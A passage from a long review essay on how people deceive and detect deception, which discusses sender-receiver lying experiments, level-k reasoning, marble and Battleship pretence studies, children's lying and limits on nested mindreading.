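| Choice and first-order belief | negative | −0.21 | positive | 0.46 |
| Choice and second-order belief | negative | 0.03 | negative | 0.20 |
| First-order and second-order belief | positive | 0.47 | negative | 0.21 |

Receivers acted on whether they believed the message, as they should. But both correlations involving what they thought the sender expected had the wrong sign. Receivers who thought the sender expected them to follow the message followed it 72% of the time, compared with 60% for those who thought the sender expected distrust. With 128 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.36. The effect may be slight, but the negative relationship that the receivers' incentives call for is unlikely given these data.

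Senders took advantage of trust. Of those who thought the receiver would probably follow, 42% lied, compared with 25% of those who thought the receiver probably would not. Jawer and colleagues concluded that receivers fail to foresee this, and that the sender in their game appears to be "smarter" than the receiver.

The test was easier for senders, though. A sender's two beliefs should rise together, because a receiver who believes the message will probably follow it. A receiver's two beliefs should move in opposite directions, but seeing this requires the further step of realizing that the sender will exploit trust. Someone who gives high answers to both questions, out of general trustfulness or a liking for high numbers, therefore looks consistent as a sender and inconsistent as a receiver. A sender's second-order belief is involved in two comparisons, and only the one with the sender's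 choice requires a similar reversal. Senders should have lied more when they thought the receiver believed them, but the correlation was 0.03, which is almost no relationship.

Participants also stated their beliefs after making their choice. A receiver may have followed the message without considering the sender's expectations and then, when asked, assumed that the sender would expect what the receiver had just done. Jawer and colleagues consider a similar possibility, the "illusion of transparency", in which receivers overestimate how well the sender can guess their plans. They reply that even a receiver who thinks the sender can guess their plans should expect the sender to exploit this, and so should doubt the message. They are right, so the receivers missed the same step under either explanation. But if the belief formed only after the choice, the experiment provides little evidence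 of what receivers had in mind when they decided.

### Following the message was the better choice

Two thirds of messages were true, so a receiver who always followed the message would have averaged 9.33 euros. Receivers earned more than senders, and Jawer and colleagues report averages of 9.03 and 7.17 euros, but these add up to 16.20 even though each pair shared exactly 16. Averages calculated from the overall rates of truth-telling and following are closer, at about 8.40 euros for receivers and 7.60 for senders.

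The receivers may have lost no money by being inconsistent. Senders who expected to be followed still told the truth 58% of the time, so a receiver who knew of that expectation would earn 8.64 euros on average by following the message and 7.36 by going against it. Even among the senders who were most confident of being followed, half told the truth, so a receiver who knew the sender's expectations perfectly would have had no reason to distrust anyone.

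The experiment shows that people held inconsistent beliefs, but it doesn't show that they fell for a lie they could have detected by reasoning better. Receivers who reasoned exactly as game theory recommends, and who assumed that senders care only about money, would have distrusted the senders they thought expected to be believed, and would have earned less as a result.

### When receivers have already been senders

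Receivers who had already played the sender followed the message 51% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had not. Since the order was random, playing the sender first probably made them less trusting. The correlation between the former senders' choices and their second-order beliefs was only 0.05, although the drop from 0.20 was too small to rule out chance.

The earlier experiment by Peeters and colleagues fits this pattern. All 168 participants answered the sender's questions before the receiver's, and 49% followed the message. Senders told the truth 64% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the later study. But receivers' trust varied, and it was lower in both groups that had first decided whether to lie.

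This hardly counts as an improvement in reasoning. The experienced receivers became more suspicious while the senders stayed just as honest, so the receivers' expected earnings fell to about 8 euros, the same as they would have earned by tossing a coin. Their choices also didn't come to depend on the sender's expectations in the right way, because the correlation never turned negative. They may have become more suspicious simply because they remembered that lying was possible.

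### Starting from the literal meaning

Jawer and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. To form a second-order belief, the sender has to think about how the receiver connects the message with the table, and that link is easy to grasp because the message names a table. The receiver has to think about how the sender connects the message with the receiver's choice of option, which the message doesn't mention. This could explain why receivers find the reasoning harder, but not why their beliefs should be related in the wrong direction.

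To explain this, they turn to the truth default, the tendency to believe what one is told unless something prompts suspicion. The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed this idea into a theory in 2014. If receivers find the strategic reasoning hard, it will have little influence on their answers, and a slight lean towards trust could determine the sign of the correlation. A trusting receiver says that the message is probably true, follows it, and assumes the sender expects this. A warier receiver gives lower answers throughout, so across many people the answers rise and fall together.

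*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the D-Day landings, when the Allies made it look as though they would invade at Calais and then attacked Normandy. Commanders do try to mislead one another, and sometimes they succeed, but equilibrium theory can't explain this in a game between enemies whose messages don't directly affect payoffs. If a message carried information, the enemy would use it in ways that hurt the sender, so the sender would stop sending anything informative, and the enemy should ignore all messages.

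Crawford's solution was a level-k model with an unusual starting point. In most games, modellers assume that level-0 players choose at random, but here a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes the message. Crawford (2019) justifies this choice in a later lecture, *Deceived while Rational?*, by arguing that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then think about motives. If each level responds to the level below it in the other role, the players in the two-table game behave as follows.

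| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | follows |
| 1 | lies | follows |
| 2 | lies | goes against the message |
| 3 | tells the truth | goes against the message |

At level 1, the sender has already learned to lie, while the receiver is still responding to an honest sender and behaves no differently from a receiver who has not thought at all. Receivers need a second step before their behaviour changes. If most people take only one step, senders will look cunning and receivers gullible, although both have done the same amount of thinking. (By level 3, the sender deceives by telling the truth.)

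Crawford's model also includes fully rational players, who know how common each level is. If rational players are rare, a rational sender chooses the message that will fool the most common kind of receiver, but if there are enough of them, the game returns to the equilibrium in which messages have no effect. Whether a lie is worth telling therefore depends on how many receivers stop reasoning after a few steps.

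The model fits the receivers in the two-table game better than the senders. Senders at levels 1 and 2 should lie, but only a third of them did. Peeters and colleagues' results suggest that this is because many people would rather not lie. As senders, 36 of their participants thought the receiver was equally likely to follow the message or not, so truth and lies would pay equally well, and 27 of these told the truth. Senders were also more truthful when they believed that the receiver expected the truth, with their own prediction of the receiver's choice held constant. Peeters and colleagues interpret this as guilt about letting someone down. When 86 other people played with the same payoffs but no messages, players' second-order beliefs no longer mattered.

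This may also account for the 0.03 in the table. A sender who thinks "the receiver believes me" has a financial reason to lie and a moral reason not to, and across many senders the two effects could cancel out. A second-order belief may therefore have influenced people's choices even if the data show no relationship between them.

Crawford also describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which receivers could discount a message to varying degrees. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported one to the receiver, who then chose a number. Receivers did best by choosing the true number, while senders did best if the receiver chose a number higher than the truth by a fixed amount, which was 0, 1 or 2 depending on the condition. With a gap of 1, a sender who saw a 2 would want the receiver to choose 3, and would report 3 to anyone credulous. A receiver who foresaw this would subtract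 1 from the report. With a gap of 2, receivers should in equilibrium have ignored the report and always chosen 3. Senders exaggerated in the direction that would help them, but stayed closer to the truth than they would in any equilibrium. Receivers were too credulous, choosing higher numbers than they should have given how much senders exaggerated, but many clearly made some allowance for exaggeration.

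### What accuracy at spotting lies can show

People are poor at telling lies from truths. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo, which Oey and colleagues cite, put average accuracy at 54%, where guessing would give 50%. In *Lying is easy*, a short article about the two-table experiment, Weizsäcker writes that police interrogators and judges do poorly too. Weizsäcker suggests that listeners may do poorly partly because they fail to think through a speaker's incentives.

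Poor performance in lie-detection studies is doubtful evidence that people ignore what a liar expects of them, because most of these studies gave them little opportunity to consider it. Oey and colleagues point out that this research has concentrated on surface cues, such as facial expressions and pauses, which are poor indicators of lying. Even an observer who fully understands the speaker's reasoning will do badly if the speaker's face is the only evidence.

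Better cues help somewhat. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) reports figures from an experiment by Verschuere and colleagues in which people judged written transcripts. Those who considered only a statement's level of detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who weighed four cues. The improvement came from using a better cue and required no thought about what the speaker expected.

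### Liars who trust other people

A receiver who finds it hard to imagine the sender's reasoning can ask a simpler question, "What would I have done?" Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *Do Liars Believe?*, had 60 people play both roles in an investment game to compare each person's trust with their own honesty. The investment was equally likely to be good or bad, and only the sender knew which. The receiver could keep $10 or invest it and get back $18 if the investment was good and nothing if it was bad. The sender earned $13 if the receiver invested and nothing otherwise.

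As senders, 60% of the participants described a bad investment as good. As receivers, 67% invested when told that the investment was good. For 26 of the 60, the choice they made as a receiver was the wrong response to a sender like themselves. Many of these people believed the same message that they used to lie as senders.

Investing was a good bet. All but one of the senders reported a good investment truthfully and 60% lied about bad ones, so a favourable report was true about 62% of the time. Investing was worth 11.18 dollars on average, compared with 10 dollars for keeping the money, and would have stopped paying only if more than 80% of senders had lied. When Sheremeta and Shields asked participants to predict what the others would do, the average predictions were close to the truth. Most of the liars who invested had evidently concluded that enough other people were more honest than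 they were.

These people would have reached a worse answer by assuming that others would act as they themselves would. If everyone had lied about bad investments, a favourable report would have carried no information and investing would have been worth only 9 dollars. The two players' interests also partly coincided, since both gained when the receiver put money into a good investment. Receivers therefore had more reason to trust than with the two tables, where one player's win was always the other's loss.

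### Lies that have to be believable

In the two-table game, a lie about Table A looks exactly like the truth about Table B. Most lies outside the laboratory can be more or less plausible, and a liar has to decide how far to depart from the truth. Oey and colleagues built this choice into a game in which both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten at random and reports how many are red, and the receiver either accepts the report or challenges it.

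Suppose the sender earns points for red marbles and the receiver for blue. If the receiver accepts a report of seven red marbles, the sender gets seven points and the receiver three, whatever the sender drew. If the receiver challenges a false report, the sender loses five points and the receiver gains five. If the receiver challenges a true report, both players score as reported, but the receiver loses five points for the false accusation.

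Oey and colleagues describe the two players with a pair of equations. Write *k* for the true number of red marbles, *k*\* for the reported number, and *c* for the receiver's response, which is either to accept or to challenge. The value of a response to the receiver is

*V*<sub>R</sub>(*c* | *k*\*) ∝ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *U*<sub>R</sub>(*c*; *k*, *k*\*) · *P*<sub>S</sub>(*k*\* | *k*) · *P*(*k*),

and the value of a report to the sender is

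*V*<sub>S</sub>(*k*\* | *k*) ∝ Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *U*<sub>S</sub>(*k*\*; *c*, *k*) · *P*<sub>R</sub>(*c* | *k*\*).

The *U* terms are the points at stake. In the first equation, the receiver weights each number the sender might have drawn by how likely that draw is, *P*(*k*), and by how likely the sender would then be to make this report, *P*<sub>S</sub>. In the second, the sender weights the points from each response by how likely the receiver is to give it, *P*<sub>R</sub>.

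For example, suppose a sender has drawn four red marbles and thinks that the receiver would challenge a report of seven 20% of the time and a report of nine 50% of the time. Reporting seven would earn the sender an average of 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 5 = 4.6 points, and reporting nine would earn 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 points. Telling the truth would earn four points, even if the receiver challenged it. The sender would therefore do best by reporting seven, but would do worse by reporting nine than by telling the truth.

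The two equations depend on each other because the receiver needs to know how the sender reports, which depends on how the sender thinks the receiver responds, and so on. Between opponents, this chain of reasoning can cycle, as it does in the game with the two boxes. Oey and colleagues end the chain by using a cognitive hierarchy, in which each player responds to a mixture of opponents who reason through fewer steps.

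They compared this account with three simpler accounts of how senders behave. In the first, all senders are equally averse to large lies and add a little to the truth. In the second, some senders never lie and the rest add a little. In the third, senders want points but assume that receivers challenge at random, so they should always tell the biggest lie available. In all three, senders have no reason to change their lies when the mix of marbles in the box changes. But if senders consider what the receiver will find plausible, they should claim more red marbles when the box contains more.

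The first experiment had 212 participants, who each played 100 rounds and switched roles every round. They believed they were playing another person, but their opponent was a computer. After the practice rounds, they did not learn whether individual lies or challenges had succeeded, and saw only the running scores every five rounds. The box contained 20%, 50% or 80% red marbles, and the sender earned points for either red or blue.

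Senders lied more often when their draw was bad for them, and they adjusted their lies to the mix of marbles in the box. For senders who earned points for red and had drawn five red marbles, lines fitted to the data give an average false report of 4.80 red marbles when the box was 20% red, 5.48 when it was half red and 6.33 when it was 80% red. The 4.80 average is below five, so some of the false reports must have worked against the sender. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including mistakes.

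Receivers were also selective about which reports they accepted. When half the marbles in the box were red, they were most willing to accept a report of 3.61 red marbles if the sender wanted red and 6.64 if the sender wanted blue. Both figures would have been five if receivers had challenged only reports that were unlikely to arise by chance. Receivers also accepted higher numbers when the box had more red marbles. Those who earned points for blue were most willing to accept a report of 2.52 red marbles when the box was 20% red and 4.59 when it was 80% red.

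A sender might adjust lies to the box only because some numbers seem more natural than others, without thinking about the receiver. The second experiment, with 258 participants, tested this possibility by giving the two players different views. The sender saw the whole box and knew which part of it the receiver could see through a window. A box with 20% red marbles might show 80% red through the window. Senders' lies followed the receiver's view far more than their own. The receiver's view accounted for about 12% of the variation in lies, and the sender's view accounted for 0.3%. Senders also lied more often when the window made large claims easier to believe.

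When Oey and colleagues asked senders what the receiver believed about the box, the senders' answers were biased towards what they themselves could see. The experiment is still good evidence that liars consider what their audience believes.

### What the marble receivers needed to know

The evidence about receivers is weaker. Oey and colleagues argue that both senders and receivers in their game reason at level 2 or higher, but each of the receivers' two habits can be explained without reference to the sender's expectations.

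Receivers may challenge high reports partly because more points depend on them. Participants were trying to beat their opponent by as many points as possible. When the sender earns points for red, a successful challenge to a report of *k*\* improves the receiver's lead by 2*k*\* points compared with accepting it, and a false accusation worsens it by five. Challenging is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a lie is above

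5 / (5 + 2*k*\*).

This is 56% for a report of two red marbles and 24% for a report of eight. A receiver who thought every report was equally likely to be a lie should still challenge the high ones more. Oey and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for low reports would produce the same pattern as knowing the sender's motive.

Adjusting to the box takes even less reasoning about the sender. If 20% of the marbles are red, a draw with exactly eight red marbles happens about once in 13,600 tries. If 80% are red, it happens about 30% of the time. A receiver who knows only that people sometimes lie therefore has reason to be more suspicious of a report of eight in the first case. Considering that the sender wants a high number would sharpen the judgment, and the receivers may well have done this, as receivers seemed to in Oey and Vul's earlier marble game. Even then, they would not need to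 consider what the sender expects them to do.

In the two-table game, receivers have neither kind of help. The tables are equally likely, so neither message is more plausible than the other, and the same amount of money depends on both. Every sender wants to mislead, so a receiver can't use the motive to judge whether a particular message is false. The only thing left to consider is what the sender expects the receiver to do, and receivers failed to use this correctly. The findings are compatible if receivers consider whether a message could be true and whether the sender gains if they believe it, but rarely consider what the sender thinks they'll do.

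If so, depth alone does not explain the difficulty, because "the sender wants a high number" and "the sender expects me to follow" each attribute one mental state to one other person. From the first, the receiver can tell directly which reports are suspicious. The second helps only if the receiver also works out what a sender with that expectation would do, and then does the opposite.

Repetition might also have contributed. The marble players alternated between lying and judging for 100 rounds, which Oey and colleagues suggest may have encouraged them to consider the other side. Receivers did not improve over the rounds, so if switching roles helped them, it did so early. The two-table results show that even one turn as the sender can change how much people trust, but not that it teaches receivers to use the sender's expectations.

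Reversing the marble window experiment would test receivers more directly. Suppose the receiver secretly sees the whole box, which is mostly blue, while the sender believes the receiver has seen only a window full of red. The sender should feel safe telling large lies, and a receiver who considers the sender's expectations should be especially wary of high reports. If the window showed mostly blue, this receiver should expect more cautious lies. A receiver who thinks only about the sender's goal and the real contents of the box would respond the same way in both cases. This version would demand more of receivers than the two tables do, because the thought it requires ("the sender thinks I think the box is mostly red") has depth two.

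A test at depth one could keep the two tables and tell receivers the sender's estimate of how likely they are to follow. The senders would have to be computer players programmed to lie whenever they predict that the receiver will follow, since human senders tell the truth often enough that following is the best choice anyway. If receivers still followed after being told that such a sender predicted they would, their difficulty would be in using the prediction, since they would not have had to guess it.

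## How far ahead does a successful deceiver have to think?

A deceiver usually has to think only one step further than the target. Thinking further than that can backfire, as it can for Ann in the game with the two boxes. Taking that one step also looks easy, because deceivers can ask what they would do themselves if they didn't know the answer. Experiments support both points fairly well. Senders who expect disbelief, and so try to mislead with the truth, tend to lose money because most receivers trust them. People can also imitate their own ignorance closely enough to fool observers, although they seem to rely on a simplified picture of how they think.

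### One step further than the target

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) formalises the argument using three kinds of simulated player. A reactive player responds to events without modelling anyone else. An observant player assumes that others are reactive and infers their goals from their actions. A manipulative player predicts what the observant player will infer and chooses actions that steer the inference. For example, when two players repeatedly divide some money, a manipulative player might begin with offers that hide how much it is willing to give.

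A deceiver needs to think only one step further ahead than the target, however far ahead the target thinks. The observant player can't model the manipulator correctly because the manipulator's plan contains a model of the observant player, who would have to model themselves from the outside to understand it. The same is true at every level. But this impossibility applies to simulated players whose depth of reasoning never changes, while a person who usually takes others at their word can still start to wonder what a car dealer wants them to think.

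Reasoning beyond depth two seems to bring little further advantage. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes computer players that try to conceal which team they are on. Their designers limited them to depth two, citing earlier work in which agents with depth one or two beat shallower opponents but deeper reasoning added little.

Thinking one step ahead of the target does not guarantee success, because the target can become suspicious without understanding the trick. Alon and colleagues gave their shallower players a way to notice when an opponent's behaviour didn't match anything they expected. These players could then stop trusting their inferences and respond defensively, for instance by rejecting an offer so that both sides got nothing. The threat of this response reduced exploitation and led to more equal outcomes. A deceiver therefore also has to behave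 as the target would expect an honest person to.

### Pretending not to know

To act surprised, guests of honour who have found out about their surprise party have to work out where they would have looked first, and how long they would have taken to recover, if they had known nothing. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) tested how well people can do this by asking 1,001 adults to play a game while pretending not to know the solution.

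In Battleship, 500 participants searched a grid of 25 squares for three ships. In Hangman, the other 501 guessed letters to uncover a word from a known category, such as fruit. Everyone played five ordinary games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen. In these pretend games, participants were promised a bonus for playing like someone who couldn't see the solution.

Pretenders at Battleship took an average of 15.83 guesses to find the ships, compared with 16.05 in ordinary games. Twenty people lowered the pretenders' average by ignoring the point of the task and going straight to the ships. Without them, the averages were still close, at 16.11 for pretenders and 15.94 for ordinary games. Pretenders at Hangman made too many wrong guesses, averaging 2.80 instead of 1.94. But they knew which words should cause trouble, since their number of wrong guesses for each word had a rank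 correlation of 0.97 with that of genuine players.

Pretenders also imitated small details of genuine play. A Battleship player who has just hit both squares of a two-square ship has reason to check whether they belong to the three-square ship, unless that one has already sunk. Genuine players made this check 52% of the time when the larger ship was still afloat and 4% of the time when it wasn't. Pretenders, who could see that the check was pointless, made it 22% and 4% of the time. They also slowed down after a hit, as genuine players did.

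Participants then watched replays of other people's games and tried to identify the pretenders. They were right 51% of the time in both games, where guessing would give 50%. The replays did contain usable clues, since a simple statistical classifier reached 72% in Battleship and 60% in Hangman using only a player's typical decision time, how sensible the guesses were and how many were irrational. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled games, but the judges had all just played as pretenders themselves and still did not beat chance.

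Players who fooled more judges were no better at spotting pretence, with rank correlations of −0.05 in Battleship and 0.00 in Hangman. Mazor and colleagues infer that pretending and spotting pretence rely on at least partly different mental processes. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because each judge made only five judgments and the group as a whole performed at chance, so the judges' scores were too noisy to correlate much with anything.

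### A cartoon of one's own mind

The replays suggest how people managed the pretence. Genuine Battleship players chose a square 109 milliseconds faster when it turned out to contain a ship than when it didn't. Pretenders exaggerated the difference to 293 milliseconds. Their games were also too typical. They rarely acted out a very lucky or unlucky game, and the standard deviation of misses across their games was 1.61, compared with 2.60 in ordinary play.

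Mazor and colleagues conclude that people simulate a simplified "cartoon" of their own decision-making. Two results count against the alternative explanation that people put the solution out of mind and played normally. People repeated similar sequences of guesses from one game to the next, whereas any knowledge that leaked through should have made their games more erratic. The main findings also held when the researchers removed the 42 people who said they had tried to suppress or ignore the solution.

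The cartoon was least accurate about which ideas would have come to mind. Some Hangman players had to complete the name of a fruit, "_A_A_A". Of those who didn't know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, presumably thinking of a banana. Of the pretenders who knew the answer was BANANA, 78% guessed B or N, compared with only 29% of those who knew it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group avoided P, evidently realising that papaya would be hard to guess, but then chose letters that fitted neither fruit.

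This limits how far deceivers can rely on themselves as a model. In Battleship, the rules specify all the possibilities, and pretenders only have to weigh them as an ignorant player would. In the fruit puzzle, pretenders also have to predict which possibility an ignorant player would think of, which is harder when they know the answer. A thief who knows where the jewels are may likewise misjudge which hiding place a detective would think of first.

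The instructions deliberately did not mention an observer, so that players would concentrate on their own behaviour. In principle, the task required a depth of zero, because a player could succeed without attributing thoughts to anyone else. Some players may have imagined a sceptical observer anyway, which could be why they avoided suspiciously lucky games.

### Misleading with the truth

Some deceptions seem to require much more. Crawford takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao can flee by a good main road or an awful side road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the side road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes the side road and walks into the ambush.

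If Kongming worked this out from Cao Cao's reasoning, he needed a thought such as "he will think I want him to think I'm there", which has depth three. But he might have known only that Cao Cao distrusts what his enemies show him. Then the thought "he won't believe the fires" was enough, and it has depth one, like the thought behind an ordinary lie.

In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, a 2007 working paper published in the *Economic Journal* in 2009, Sutter looked for people who deceive by telling the truth. Senders saw how much each of two options would pay them and a receiver, then sent the receiver a message claiming that one option would pay the receiver more. The receiver chose an option knowing only what the message said about the payments. In one version, option A paid the sender 5 euros and the receiver 15, while option B paid the sender 15 and the receiver 5.

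Sutter also asked the senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. He classed those who told the truth but expected the receiver to go against their message as "sophisticated truth-tellers". Counting only false messages as deception would miss these senders, who made up 25%, 28% and 32% of the total in three versions with different payments.

Sutter recognised that a truthful sender might expect disbelief without wanting it. To check, he filmed 68 teams of two or three people as they discussed which message to send. Of the 37 teams that told the truth and expected the receivers to go against their message, 34 said that they would earn more because the receivers would not believe them. The other three wanted to avoid lying. Some teams noticed that the receivers might foresee the trick, that they themselves could foresee this, and so on without end. All of these teams told the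 truth.

According to Sutter, deceiving someone by telling a truth you expect them to disbelieve takes one more step of reasoning than a plain lie. The teams' recorded reasoning doesn't quite establish that. Predicting "they won't believe us" takes no more steps than predicting "they will believe us", because a team could simply assume that people are generally suspicious. Only the teams that discussed the endless chain of second-guessing clearly went further.

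For most individual senders, the trick was a mistake. In the version with payments of 5 and 15 euros, 74% of receivers followed the message. If they were equally likely to follow a true or a false one, which they had no way to tell apart, a plain lie would have earned

0.74 × 15 + 0.26 × 5 = 12.40

euros on average, while a true message would have earned

0.26 × 15 + 0.74 × 5 = 7.60.

Senders who tried to exploit distrust were preparing for a more suspicious receiver than they were likely to meet.

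### Separating the tricksters from the pessimists

The films showed what teams intended, but individuals don't explain their choices aloud. *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024) therefore added a second game for 593 individual senders. The payments and messages were the same, but the message itself determined which option both players received. The receiver saw the message but made no choice.

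In this second game, a sender can't gain by telling the truth in the hope of disbelief, so one who wants the larger payment has to send the false message. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues used this choice to interpret what the same person had done in the first game. If a sender had told the truth in the first game while expecting disbelief, then lied in the second to get the money, the researchers classed the earlier truth as a trick. If the sender told the truth again, they classed that person as a "pessimistic truth-teller", who prefers honesty but doubts that others will believe them.

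The table shows how many senders fell into each group. Bold marks the groups that Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues counted as intending to deceive in the first game.

| Message in first game | What the sender expected the receiver to do | Deceptive by Sutter's method? | True message in second game | False message in second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | go against it | yes | 27 | **41** |
| True | follow it | no | 177 | **56** |
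| False | follow it | yes | **36** | **187** |
| False | go against it | no | 18 | **51** |

Of the 68 people whom Sutter's method would class as sophisticated truth-tellers, 27 (40%) were pessimists. The new method removed these 27 from the count of senders with deceptive intentions but added 107 people whose stated expectations had made them look innocent, so the total rose from 291 (49.1%) to 371 (62.5%). Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suspect that many of the 107 had misreported their expectations to hide or excuse what they had done.

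This explanation is more convincing for some of them than for others. The 51 people in the bottom row probably weren't trying to help, since they sent a false message, said they had expected the receiver to reject it, and then lied again when doing so was certain to cost the receiver money. The 56 who told the truth and said they expected trust are harder to judge. A false message in the second game takes money from the receiver but doesn't trick anyone into a bad choice, so someone who objects to the trick but is willing to take the money could have been honest in the first game and lied in the second. Without these 56 people, the total would be 53.1%, only slightly above the figure from the old method. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues acknowledge that some people's preferences may have differed between the two games.

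Deception through truth was also rarer here than in Sutter's experiment. The 41 confirmed cases were 7% of senders, and adding all 56 doubtful ones would raise the share to only 16%. The second game explains part of the difference, but even by Sutter's method the share in this sample was only 11.5%. Plain lies by senders who expected to be trusted were far more common, at 38%. That expectation was usually right, since 87% of receivers followed the message.

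Some deceivers use the truth to prepare for a later lie. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* describes a repeated game in which one period counted five or ten times as much as the others. About 28% of senders told the trut​h until just before this period and then lied in it, and receivers trusted them too much. Such senders plan several turns ahead, but they can do so with only one level of mental simulation ("by then they will think I'm honest"), because looking far ahead is a different skill from nesting one mind inside another.

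### Children who lie before they can follow nested beliefs

Children can generally deceive before they can answer questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, as we would expect if an ordinary lie needs so little depth. They begin laying false tracks at around four, but Arslan and colleagues found that most five- and six-year-olds still failed a question of that kind.

Children may begin to lie before they fully understand false beliefs. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children* followed children for about eight months, using a game in which they could protect their stickers by pointing to an empty cup. Children's understanding that other people may want different things predicted how their lying developed, while their understanding that others may not know what they know was only a marginal predictor. A child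 who sees that the experimenter wants the stickers, and has noticed that people look where someone points, may not need to think about what the experimenter believes.

*Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* draws a similar distinction between taking an opponent's perspective and exploiting regularities in the opponent's behaviour. A study described in the review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* may be an example of the second method. Six of fourteen autistic adolescents and adults passed a deception task, but only two of the six could correctly predict where their opponent would look. The sample is very small, and other studies in the review found that participants who understood false beliefs better also deceived more successfully.

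Understanding nested beliefs seems to matter more after a lie has been told. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* summarises research in which preschoolers' understanding of false beliefs predicted whether they lied, while their understanding of beliefs about beliefs predicted whether they avoided giving themselves away in what they said next. For example, a child who denies having peeked at a toy and then names it has failed to consider that a child who hadn't peeked wouldn't know what the toy was.

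Sher, Koenig and Rustichini (2014), in *Children's strategic theory of mind*, studied when children can handle an opponent who may also be scheming. As Blakey (2014) describes in *Now we know why it's so hard to deceive children*, children aged three to nine and adults played two games. In the first, each player took between one and five stickers. The player who took fewer kept the stickers, and the other got nothing. If they tied, both got nothing. Most children under four took five and lost. Seven-year-olds took one or two, as adults did. This doesn't necessarily mean they worked through a chain of thoughts about the opponent, because a player who takes one sticker can never be undercut.

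The second game is better evidence. One player knew which of two boxes held a sweet and pointed to one of them. The other player then chose a box and kept the sweet if it was there. Otherwise, the first player kept it. When children older than seven did the pointing, they mostly pointed to the empty box but sometimes told the truth, so that the experimenter couldn't always win by choosing the other box. This takes more thought than a single lie, because the child has to allow for the experimenter learning to expect lies. But the children's play moved towards the equilibrium with experience, so some of them may have learned from earlier rounds that being unpredictable helps.

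Unwillingness may also explain why some children don't deceive. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports a similar game with children from the Hai||om, an indigenous people of Namibia. One child saw where a reward was and marked one of two plates with a stick, then a rival guessed where the reward was. The children were suspicious of their rivals' hints but did not give misleading ones. A study in the systematic review *Competition in Early Childhood* found that children deceived familiar peers less than unfamiliar ones, although their reasoning ability was presumably the same with both.

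### The effort of telling a lie

The psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues argue that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar may have to invent a story that fits what the listener already knows, remember it, hold back what really happened and watch for signs of disbelief. They suggest that interviewers could expose liars by making the interview harder, for example by asking for events in reverse order. If they are right, deception is harder than it sounds in an account where deceivers simply consult their own minds and stay one step ahead.

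Experiments showing that people can find a misleading action give little evidence about whether the same people could keep up a false story for an hour. In two-message experiments such as Sutter's, the lie is already written, so senders never have to invent anything or answer a follow-up question. The thieves in the snack study had to plan a longer route home, but nobody interviewed them about it.

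Most of the mental effort that Vrij and colleagues describe, however, doesn't depend on how many levels deep the liar reasons about other minds. Remembering an invented alibi takes effort even if the liar's only thought about the listener is "she will believe I was at home". The Battleship pretenders had to act as if they didn't know what they could see throughout the game, and their guesses were less sensible than in ordinary play, although the task didn't require them to think about anyone else's mind. The need to keep a story consistent could also explain why understanding beliefs about beliefs helps children after they have lied, since they have to keep track of what the listener now thinks they know.

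We also can't tell from the extra effort of lying whether planning a deception is easier than seeing through one. That requires comparing liars with the people trying to catch them, whereas research on cognitive load mostly compares liars with people telling the truth. An experimenter could make both players in a sender-receiver game remember a long number while they decide. If the load harmed receivers' choices more than senders', even when both roles required the same depth of reasoning, something other than depth would have to explain the difference.

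## How many nested thoughts can people keep track of?

Psychologists have often reported that most adults can follow four or five nested mental states, which is more than any of the senders and receivers in the lying games needed. The figure comes from questions about short stories, and people can answer many of them correctly after following only part of the chain. In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* (2023), Wilson, Hruby and colleagues blocked most of these shortcuts, and success at depth five fell from 80% to 17%. Most people seem to manage a depth of about two in an unfamiliar story or puzzle, and some get further with time, help and a reason to try.

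### The office prankster

The claim goes back to 1998, when Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall gave 77 people five short stories about everyday social situations and asked who thought what, a test that became known as the Imposing Memory Task. *The lazy mindreader* (Van Duijn, 2016) reprints a story from a later version. Sam needs a tax disc for his car and asks his colleague Henry where to find a post office. Henry sends him to Elm Street, but the post office has moved to Bold Street, and it has closed by the time Sam gets there. Henry is known for his pranks, so Sam wonders whether Henry misled him on purpose. Another colleague, Pete, thinks this unlikely because Sam had been so anxious about the disc.

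Participants heard the story twice, then judged statements as true or false. The statement "Henry wanted to play a trick" has depth one. One of the deepest statements was that Pete wanted Sam to know that Pete believed Henry had not meant to mislead him. It has depth five if misleading someone counts as wanting them to believe something. Other statements tested memory for plain facts, such as why the first post office was closed.

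*Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) summarises the early results. In the 1998 study, accuracy fell from 85% at depth four to below 50% at depth five, but stayed above 90% on memory questions with up to six facts. In 2007, James Stiller and Dunbar extended the questions to depth eight and found that the depth at which people failed varied around an average of four. Nathan Oesch and Dunbar revised the stories again in 2017 and tested up to depth nine. According to Wilson and colleagues, the great majority of adults in the recent studies succeeded at depths four and five, and a notable minority did well even at depth eight. Researchers disagree about whether the limit is four, five or six partly because some count the reader's own thought and others don't.

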